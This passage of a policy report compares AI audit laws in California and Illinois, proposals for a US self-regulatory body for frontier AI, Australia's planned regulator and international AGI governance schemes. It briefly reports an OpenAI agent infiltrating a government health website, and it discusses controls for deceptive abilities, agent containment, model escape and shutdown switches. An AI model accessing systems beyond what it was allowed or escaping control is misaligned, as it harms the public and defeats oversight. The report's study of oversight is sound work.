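The main benefit is probably credibility with customers. In 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee criticized the liability shield but suggested that the trust of consumers, businesses and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. Developers may also want to prepare for compulsory assessments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the law as a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits.

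### The registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO, by contrast, must be able to assess how dangerous an AI system is.

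Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor pays a fee, lists its qualifications and describes its procedures, but does not have to pass a test of expertise. It must then follow independence rules. For example, it may not audit systems it helped to build, or assign staff who had an important role at the client in the work being audited within the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred audit staff from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars this only while they are working on the audit.

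Licensed accountants can instead meet most of these duties by following their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond or correct the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. But the auditor gives its findings to the company it audited, and the law does not require either to publish them or send them to the state.

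### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois took a different approach in SB 315, which also became law in 2026. It requires large developers of frontier AI to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

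Auditors can examine any material they reasonably need. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duties to publish and follow a safety framework, and whether the developer's internal controls work. They must also describe their methods and any conflicts of interest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

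Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

| | IVO in California | Registered auditor in California | Auditor in Illinois |
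|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire one? | No | Not under AB 1405 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| What the assessor examines | The risks of an AI system | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the Illinois law, and internal controls |
| Who receives the findings | The law does not specify | The audited company | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report |
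| Starting date | Agency must publish criteria by January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 at the earliest |

The Illinois audit is harder for a developer to avoid or hide, but it mainly shows whether the developer obeyed the law. A developer that followed a poor safety framework could still release a dangerous model.

### A developer looks for a lenient verifier

Suppose a California developer in 2029 already sells a model to a few customers and wants a favourable assessment before offering it to hospitals. It asks three designated verifiers for proposals. The first wants six weeks with the model's safeguards switched off, the second wants three weeks, and the third offers to repeat the developer's own tests in four days. All three charge ordinary rates, and none ties its fee to the result. The developer hires the third and advertises the favourable report.

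The two rejected verifiers might suspect what happened, but SB 813 does not require them to report it, and their contracts might forbid them to. If they complained anyway, the agency would have to consider that they had an interest in damaging a rival. Hospitals would see a report from a state-designated organization and might not know that stricter verifiers had asked for more time.

The agency might notice from the third verifier's next annual report, if the summary of its methods is detailed enough and someone at the agency can judge it. That report could arrive months after the assessment, and it would not reveal that every client had passed, since verifiers do not have to include results.

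An employee of the third verifier might speak up sooner, but AB 1405 may not protect that person. Under SB 813, an organization can be designated even if it does not audit compliance with state law. A verifier that only tests models for dangerous abilities may therefore fall outside AB 1405's auditor registry, its system for reporting misconduct, and its protection for employees who make those reports.

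Even if the agency found out, it would first have to decide whether four days of repeated tests broke any rule. If its criteria were vague, the verifier could answer that the agency had seen and approved its methods. The agency could tighten its criteria for everyone, or, if the verifier had failed to follow appropriate standards, suspend or remove it. None of these actions would withdraw the report or the model. The developer could keep using the same verifier after the agency removed it, because the law does not require an assessor to be an IVO.

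California's attorney general enforces a separate 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Choosing a lenient verifier would not break that law unless the developer had committed to something stricter in its framework. A court could examine how thin the assessment had been, but only after the model had harmed a patient.

The Illinois law would expose some of this sooner, though the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. A four-day audit there would produce a report describing its methods, and the attorney general would receive at least a redacted version within 30 days.

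### The case for expert verifiers

Supporters of SB 813 argue that legislation cannot keep up with AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. It wanted a commission to update the standards and independent experts to apply them. The final law has no commission, but it keeps part of this flexibility by letting verifiers change their tests when a new model appears and letting the agency revise its criteria without a new law.

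Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the final bill for a different reason. It argued that ordinary audits check a company's controls, while IVOs would have the skill to test an advanced model's abilities and its potential for catastrophic harm. Anthropic would probably be a client of IVOs, so it has an interest in who they are and how they work. But it also told legislators that more was needed to make developers adopt safeguards and have independent experts evaluate them. OpenAI said it would prefer technical assessments required by federal law, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

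### Which objections the final law answers

The enacted law largely resolves the objection about liability by adopting almost exactly the position of Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people. The group had argued that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, without giving it a special defence.

An IVO cannot bind anyone or keep a model off the market, so there is much less public power for the state to control than there was in horseracing. This answers much of the complaint that the state was handing its authority to private regulators. The agency also writes the criteria itself and can decline to designate anyone if no applicant is good enough.

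The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still opposed the final bill. It argued that California should use national and international systems for accrediting assessors, and that the bill did too little to ensure verifiers were competent, although the law tells the agency to consider existing standards and align with them where practicable. The group also feared that courts would come to expect voluntary audits of every careful company. The law rules out liability solely for failing to meet a standard, but a plaintiff might still point out to a jury that the developer never had its model assessed.

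The ban on fees that depend on results only partly answers the objection about payment. It removes the crudest way to buy a favourable report, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. The state could weaken that incentive by assigning verifiers to developers or paying them from a common fund, but SB 813 does neither.

It is also unclear whether the agency would have the expertise it needs. The Assembly Appropriations Committee said the July version, with its commission, would likely cost tens of millions of dollars. The agency estimated that an early version of the auditor registry alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025)). AB 1405 lets the agency charge registration fees, but SB 813 contains no fee for verifiers and no appropriation. Without engineers of its own,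 the agency could approve methods it does not understand, as the FAA did with Boeing's software.

The Judiciary Committee's warning about a "race to the bottom" among verifiers is harder to assess. Removing the liability shield made a certificate much less valuable, which gave developers less reason to seek a lenient verifier. But verifiers would still compete for developers, whereas brokers have no more lenient alternative to FINRA. Competition also makes it easier to withdraw recognition. California could remove one verifier and leave developers with others, provided that more than a handful of organizations qualify, whereas NTIA had no replacement for ICANN in 2012.

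## Plans for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI in the United States

A developer that dislikes one of California's verifiers can hire another. During 2026, several AI companies and some officials in the Trump administration proposed a single national body, modeled on FINRA, that the most advanced developers could not avoid. By early December, the federal government had not created it. The main developers had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and three of them were planning their own standards organization.

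### From export controls to a stalled order

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the legal researcher Mark Thomas (2026) writes that he first proposed a self-regulatory body for frontier AI in April. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation of AI in June, and that Google's used the FINRA structure.

Meanwhile, the government was intervening ad hoc. In June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Eastland and Cook report in Bloomberg that Anthropic temporarily disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of the controls. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. Officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations,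 according to Thomas. Developers had learned that the government could stop a release, but they could not know in advance what it would require, which helps explain why they wanted a permanent regulator.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI in the United States. Under the plan, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and a standards body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved effective, they would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States.

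Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the body's funding, because it would need expensive engineers and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and, according to Le360 (2026), people who work on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The body could also lead a coordinated slowdown if understanding of the risks fell behind the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised the plan.

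Three days later Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. An independent regulator would report to the SEC, and the AI and financial industries would set safety standards together. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies wanted predictable treatment. The reporters could not establish how the regulator would assess models, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

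In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for developers of the most advanced models. The draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Even if signed, the order would have had much less force than the law behind FINRA, because in Thomas's view only Congress can make membership compulsory and the SRO's rules binding.

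### Members, supervisor and board in Thomas's design

Thomas's article, published on 30 July, covers much that the other plans left open. The SRO would cover every company with a model trained on at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market met that threshold. The threshold measures the scale of training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so Thomas wants to replace it eventually with a test of abilities.

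The supervising agency would set the threshold, and it could also designate companies that had clearly organized themselves to stay below it. Thomas does not leave this decision to the SRO because the threshold determines who bears the costs of compliance and who votes on the rules, and established developers would have an incentive to set it to their own advantage.

He thinks the SEC would be a poor supervisor, despite its long experience overseeing FINRA, because it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. A new agency could take years to set up. He would instead build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models. Its testing work would move out of the department's standards institute and become the core of a regulator.

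CAISI was in a weak position to supervise the SRO. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Thomas estimates that the SRO would have to pay good AI engineers about $1 million a year. If the supervisor could not afford engineers of similar skill, it might approve rules and test results it did not fully understand, which is how the FAA approved Boeing's software.

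The board would have industry governors and independent governors. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, since a seat for each company would make the board too large and let each firm push for rules that favoured it alone. The independent governors would have no material business ties to the members and would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A nominating committee would propose candidates, who would need majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could then veto the choice.

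Suppose the board has eight independent governors and five from industry. Any three industry governors could block every independent candidate who had criticized their companies. The independent governors could also block candidates, so the board would probably consist of people neither side objects to. Thomas defends the double majority as the most reliable way to find independent governors whom the industry respects, but he doesn't say what happens if no candidate gets both majorities. If seats stayed empty as independent governors' terms ended, delay would help the industry, because three vacancies would leave each side with five governors.

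### How the supervisor would get a rule written

An SRO has little reason to write more rules than its statute demands. Thomas proposes to address this by combining two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order the private body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular subject, though Thomas says the regulator cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. Under his proposal, the AI supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately.

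For example, the supervisor might want a rule on how developers keep AI agents inside a test environment. It would publish the request and take public comments. The SRO's technical staff, helped by engineers on loan from member companies, would draft the rule before the deadline, and the board would vote on it. The supervisor would then approve the text or send it back. If the SRO missed the deadline or produced a useless draft, the supervisor could write the rule itself, but it would have to give reasons and stay within subjects listed in the statute. A court could review any dispute.

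In the lift-code model, the association benefits from the ministry's dislike of the existing code. A credible threat by the supervisor to write the rule itself removes much of that advantage, because rejecting the association's proposal no longer leaves the old rule in place. The threat's credibility depends on the supervisor's ability to carry it out. The European Commission had a similar power over AI standards but had no plans to use it, even though the standards bodies had missed their deadline for nearly every standard.

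To satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, Thomas would require the supervisor to approve every SRO rule and would let the supervisor edit the rules. His limits on edits are meant to stop a political supervisor from taking over the drafting.

### Tests, penalties and the levy on computing

Members would have to get each model through a set of safety evaluations before deploying it, even for internal use. The SRO's enforcement staff, separate from the technical staff who design the tests, would also audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release.

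A developer that disputed a finding would enter settlement talks aimed at fixing the problem. If these failed, the SRO would formally decide the case, and the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then the supervisor, and finally a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing or closer monitoring. The supervisor could also enforce the rules itself, but would concentrate on serious violations that called for large fines or the suspension of a released model.

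This division fits the recent court rulings fairly well, but a refusal to clear a model could still raise a legal problem. The developer would presumably have to keep the model off the market during its appeal, and a frontier developer can lose its lead in a few months. The D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A developer could argue that a blocked release does similar damage.

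Developers could appeal strict decisions, but no outsider would have a right to challenge a lenient one, such as the SRO clearing a dangerous model, just as a cheated investor cannot force FINRA to bring a case. Thomas relies instead on the statute, which would oblige the SRO to enforce its rules, and on the supervisor, which could punish it for failing to. He also expects companies to want their rivals examined, since every rule burdens some of them more than others. That seems plausible with many members, but four or five might find it easier to be lenient with one another.

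He also tries to protect company employees who notice problems. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee that reports directly to the SRO's board. Officers who sign off on evaluations might need a licence from the SRO, which they could take to another employer. Boeing's designees had lost their regular contact with the FAA, and some kept quiet about test results that alarmed them.

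A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The SRO would set its own budget with the supervisor's approval, and the statute would fix a minimum and maximum levy rate. At 0.1 percent, for example, $300 billion of spending on computing would yield $300 million, enough to pay 300 engineers $1 million each but not to buy any computers. The levy would spread the cost beyond the SRO's members and make it harder for one developer to threaten the budget. The companies paying the levy and the SRO's members would still overlap, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

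### Whether independence has to come from a private board

Congress has traditionally made some agencies independent by limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders. Thomas argues that this no longer works after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the dismissal of an FTC commissioner. On his reading, the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the party in power. By contrast, only the SRO's private board could remove its governors, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

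The board would still depend on an agency that the president controls. A new president who opposed AI regulation could not dismiss the governors, but could replace the head of the supervising agency with someone who vetoed new governors, held the budget to the legal minimum and overturned penalties on appeal. Thomas sets a deadline for the SRO to propose rules but none for the supervisor to approve them, so the new head could block every new rule by not answering. Existing rules would last longer, because the supervisor would need legally defensible reasons to rewrite them.

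Congress could restrict the supervisor further, but then the SRO might no longer be subordinate enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Thomas suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors, which raises a related problem. The Fifth Circuit found that the horseracing authority was not part of the government, relying on the fact that Congress had not created it and the government did not appoint its board. If Congress named the SRO's first governors, that argument would be weaker, and a court might then decide that the president can dismiss them too.

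Voters may also have reason to object to a board that outlasts elections. If the president can dismiss agency heads so that voters can change how officials enforce the law, a board he cannot dismiss undermines that purpose. For central banks, Scharpf gives the usual answer that a legislature can take back the independence it granted. Congress could do the same here, but it has struggled to agree on any AI law. Companies would also elect part of this board and hold a veto over the rest, which they do not do at a central bank.

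Thomas's argument is most convincing for testing. A president might want a favoured company's model cleared or a critic's model held back, and staff who report to governors he cannot dismiss could more easily resist. The argument is less convincing for decisions about how much risk of a biological attack the public should accept in return for a more useful model. Technical knowledge cannot settle that question, and the people at risk would not elect the board. Their votes could influence the rule only through the supervisor, so every limit on the supervisor's edits would also limit their influence.

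Thomas admits that Congress could give a public regulator the same advantages, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. He thinks it won't, because it has repeatedly combined these features in SROs and never in a direct regulator. This prediction about Congress gives no reason to think a private board would make better decisions.

### A standards body without a supervising government

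The companies continued planning without the draft order after it stalled. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before then, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

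On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. As of 4 December, there was no confirmed launch.

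*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what powers it would have to enforce the standards. It could presumably expel a member or refuse to certify an auditor, but a developer could then keep operating without it, whereas a brokerage firm that loses its FINRA membership generally has to close.

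The three companies describe FINRA as their model, but their plan has no equivalent to the SEC's approval of FINRA's rules, a feature the law professor Andrew Tuch emphasized in Le360's report. ICANN also works without a government veto, but it spent two years negotiating powers for outside groups before the US government gave up its role. The Authority might win acceptance through openness and good results, but it would begin without the input legitimacy that government approval can provide.

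### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four commitments built around internal controls and independent audits. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended (alignment), and would give the staff in charge of this enough authority to act. Outside auditors would assess the company, and an independent committee of its board would review reports on its controls.

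President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He told reporters that "there should be tremendous self-regulation", while House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The accord gives the government no formal veto over a company's controls, its choice of auditor or its models.

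On 15 October the administration's AI task force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The period ends in mid-February 2027, so the task force could still return to the idea of a supervised SRO.

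On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) lists them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
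| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The dates make a broken promise easier to notice. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists can ask why. But the auditors will start up to a month before the standards for the controls are due, and probably before the Standards Authority can certify anyone. The companies also choose their own auditors, and if those auditors find a model unsafe, the accord does not require anyone to delay the model's release.

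Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". That is legally accurate, but companies may worry about how an annoyed administration could use its other powers. In June, the administration used export controls and informal requests to change two releases. NTIA similarly influenced the .xxx dispute because it held a power that it never formally used. Such pressure can make companies comply, but outsiders cannot easily see what the government asked for, and companies the White House favours may face less of it.

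The 2026 plans differ most in who could stop a release:

| Plan | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, using tests developed with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first; later, review becomes a condition of US deployment | Not specified |
| Treasury plan | AI and financial companies together, under the SEC | Not public | Not public | Not public |
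| Thomas's SRO | The SRO, with the supervisor's approval, or the supervisor if the SRO fails to act | The SRO | The SRO before release, the supervisor afterwards | The developer, to the board, the supervisor and then a court |
| Standards Authority | The Authority | Possibly auditors it certifies | Nobody, on what is known | Not public |
| White House accord | Each company, within broad commitments | The company's team and an auditor it hires | Only the company | Nobody |

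### Objections to an industry-funded regulator

Finance offers a discouraging precedent for companies that pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 crisis, the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, call this the closest analogy to an industry-funded AI evaluator. Under a compulsory self-regulatory organization, a developer could not switch to a more lenient evaluator, as issuers could with rating agencies, but the organization would still depend on the industry's money and cooperation.

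Independent governors are the usual remedy, but the three authors warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities change with them. They would also have the standards funded entirely from outside the industry, with companies paying only for shared testing equipment. Thomas's levy would not meet this condition, because AI companies are among the customers who would pay it.

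Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to who would write the rules. In September he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He later told CNBC that a small group of companies should not define the rules for everyone. Gomez has an interest in the matter because Cohere competes with these companies, but costly tests could still be easier for Google to afford than for a smaller rival.

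Hassabis partly meets this objection by giving the open side of the industry a place on the board. Thomas's elections would help smaller American developers but not Cohere, which is Canadian, because foreign companies would have to follow the SRO's rules in the United States without a vote or a seat. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Both reasons are weaker for a Canadian company than for a Chinese one. Companies could deploy a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, only if the supervisor had registered it. Thomas would make the companies that deploy such models bear the cost of compliance, because the developers have no incentive to comply. The supervisor could test models for the registry at public expense so that companies did not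 repeat each other's work.

Antitrust law is a more immediate problem for the Standards Authority. If competitors agree to hold back products until each has passed a test, the agreement may look like collusion even if the motive is safety. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis thought the body he proposed might lead, would be legally riskier. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has also warned of a cartel and argued that each company should act alone, even if that means slowing its own work. Acting alone avoids the antitrust risk but leaves a cautious company at a disadvantage.

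Le360 reports that even a purely private body would need a law to protect it from accusations of collusion. Thomas proposes a temporary alternative under the Defense Production Act, which he says would let the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability. The body would submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could then buy only from developers that followed them. This would restore a government veto without waiting for Congress. But it would need the president's support, and his administration had just let a similar plan stall.

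The Council on Foreign Relations paper also expresses doubt that an evaluator can be independent without guaranteed access. Companies currently decide what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. A statute like Thomas's could compel access, which is a strong argument for legislation over the Standards Authority or the accord. The statute would not solve the scientific problems the paper describes: benchmarks quickly become too easy, uncertainty in results goes unreported, and a test on one day reveals little about a system the developer keeps changing.

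They add that the public would not trust a body that measured only the risks companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. An SRO could answer that a narrow task is easier to do well and that other agencies can deal with employment. That reply is fair if those agencies act. If they don't, people may think the regulator protects banks from hackers but does nothing for workers who lose their jobs.

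### Australia's plan for a public regulator

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, and propose a new public regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation of models, reporting incidents quickly, publishing safety frameworks and responding to updated rules. The regulator could seek "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

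The government published its plan alongside the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate. The review's 18 recommendations included considering compulsory reporting of such incidents. A parliamentary committee had recommended each of the six duties in October.

Under this plan, companies would have no seats on the regulator and no right to write the first draft of its rules. Elected politicians would be accountable for the duties, so Australians would have a more direct say than Americans would under Thomas's design. Foreign developers would have little say, though they could decline to operate in Australia. Boeing was in a similar position when it needed each country's permission for the 737 MAX to fly there.

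A public regulator would need the same scarce engineers as an SRO, and Australia would have to find them without the industry-funded salaries that Thomas expects an SRO to offer. The announcement also left the hardest questions for consultation. The government has not yet defined a frontier company, set the penalties, decided how much of a model an independent evaluator may examine, or said whether the regulator could stop a release.

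## Proposals for an international body overseeing frontier AI

A national regulator can keep an AI model out of its own market, but it has no authority over what developers build or release elsewhere. Several proposals would create an international body to control frontier AI across borders. They differ in who would run the body from day to day, which governments could stop it, and whether it would build AI itself.

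### Building AI and overseeing it

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them into seven models by function. In one model, countries do AI research and development together, as European states do particle physics at CERN. In other models, a body coordinates national policies or enforces limits on what others build.

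A government that vetoes the release of a jointly built model gives up income from something it partly owns. A body that only oversees AI loses no sales when it refuses other people's products, so it can be stricter, but it also has less reason to notice what everyone else loses from a refusal.

### A joint project with a 52 percent American vote

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes a design for such a project. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill had earlier written with Rose Hadshar about Intelsat as a model for AI. He calls the 2026 note a work in progress and says many of its details are surely wrong.

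Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries with essential roles in making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. The companies would operate the project, and governments would supervise them through a board on which votes depend on investment.

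| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent |
| The other eight founders together | 15 percent |
| All countries in good standing | 10 percent |
| Other members, who buy in stages | 23 percent |

Companies can buy shares in the project but cannot vote. To stay in good standing, a country must not attack members or train very large models without the project's permission. Members need the same permission, so the project would both build AI and license its competitors. MacAskill accepts this conflict of interest because he wants the project to have a monopoly, which would let it slow development at dangerous moments.

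Whether a large shareholder controls such a project depends on the voting rule. Let *s* be a member's share of the votes and *t* the share a proposal needs to pass. The member can pass a proposal alone if *s* is at least *t*, and can block one alone if everyone else's share, 1 − *s*, is less than *t*.

| Share of votes | Simple majority: passes alone | Simple majority: blocks alone | Two-thirds: passes alone | Two-thirds: blocks alone |
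|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 percent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40 percent | No | No | No | Yes |
| 30 percent | No | No | No | No |

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could decide any question that required a simple majority, even if every other member disagreed. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need almost 15 more percentage points to pass anything, but the other members, with 48 percent, could pass nothing without it. If it held 40 percent, the limit in Intelsat's permanent rules, the others could outvote it by simple majority but would still fall short of two-thirds. A member with a third of the votes or less cannot block anything alone under either rule.

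MacAskill would require a two-thirds vote for major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The nine founders would hold 67 percent of the vote, just above the threshold. If a founder with just under 2 percent voted no, the others would need votes from outside the group.

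He adds that two-thirds of the founders must also agree to major decisions. The United States would then need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty at the end of the note omits this requirement and calls for only two-thirds of the votes.

The omission could let the United States make major decisions alone. Before other members buy any of the 23 percent, voting shares would total only 77 points. If the two-thirds rule counted only those, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5 percent. The same would happen if companies, which cannot vote, bought the whole 23 percent. MacAskill doesn't say how to count unsold or non-voting shares. A real treaty would need to settle that or restore the founders' test, because otherwise the allies could lose their protection without any change in the rules.

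The plan also protects the allies by physical means. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. The project would encrypt each model's weights, if that proves technically possible, and divide them among the founders so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. If any founder could use a switch alone, New Zealand, which has no veto on the board, would have one over the computers.

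As with Intelsat, the first agreement would be temporary. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat's members used their renegotiation to remove Comsat as manager, but the United States still wanted something from them. Once AGI exists, the country with most of the votes and half the computers may need its partners much less, so a deadline before AGI would protect the partners better.

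MacAskill admits that this founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

### Foreign shareholders and a host government

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) favors improving the current arrangement over creating a new organization. One or more companies would build AGI, investors from around the world would buy their shares, and the government of the country where a company is based would regulate it. He assumes that country would be the United States.

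The company could then decide not to develop or sell a product, and the host government could forbid its sale. Competition weakens the company's refusal, since a rival may sell a similar product. A government ban on sales by every company in the country prevents this domestically, but it doesn't reach developers abroad.

Other governments could exert influence by buying shares (perhaps capped at 20 percent per country), regulating products on their own territory, putting diplomatic pressure on Washington, or relying on any treaties they had signed. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their soil. Most of these measures would let a country slow or refuse a product, but it could obtain a model that the United States had blocked only by persuading Washington to allow it.

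Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than an AGI project run by the US government, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A national project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal stake in it.

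Bostrom's comparison treats money and influence as much the same thing, although his own example separates them. In it, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Suppose that of every 100 shares, 90 carry one vote, nine carry 10 and one carries 1,000. That last share would hold 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or about 85 percent. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and says that votes should ideally be widely held too. But a company with such shares could sell most of them abroad and leave control with a few founders at home.

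He also wants the host government to promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign investors to sell. The government would keep its power to block unsafe products, so investors would be protected against losing their property but not against a politically motivated ban on a particular model.

### Government vetoes over basic standards

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) that would oversee AI without building it. States, large AI companies, research institutes and civil society groups would be members. Working groups would write technical standards, and governments could veto the basic ethical standards behind them.

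Bayer would at first limit the organization to preventing global catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control. She would leave human rights out of the agreement because states disagree about them and technical bodies that avoid such questions have cooperated more successfully. A narrow task makes a government veto less dangerous, since few governments would openly oppose preventing a catastrophe, though they could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Bayer does not specify whether one government could veto a standard or several would have to act together, although that would largely determine how often standards pass.

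She argues that international bodies can compel cooperation only if they control something others need, as ICANN does with the root zone. AI has no equally good control point, so she would create one by law. Many programs use AI models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one piece of software call on another. GAITO would keep a central register of APIs for the most capable systems, and providers would sign a contract to follow its standards. Providers that broke the standards could lose access, though member states would handle enforcement.

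The register works best for models that run on their developer's computers, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without going through a registered provider. Bayer acknowledges that an AI system could do harm without an API by acting through people, but thinks the register would still make malicious attacks considerably harder.

### Accepting another country's tests

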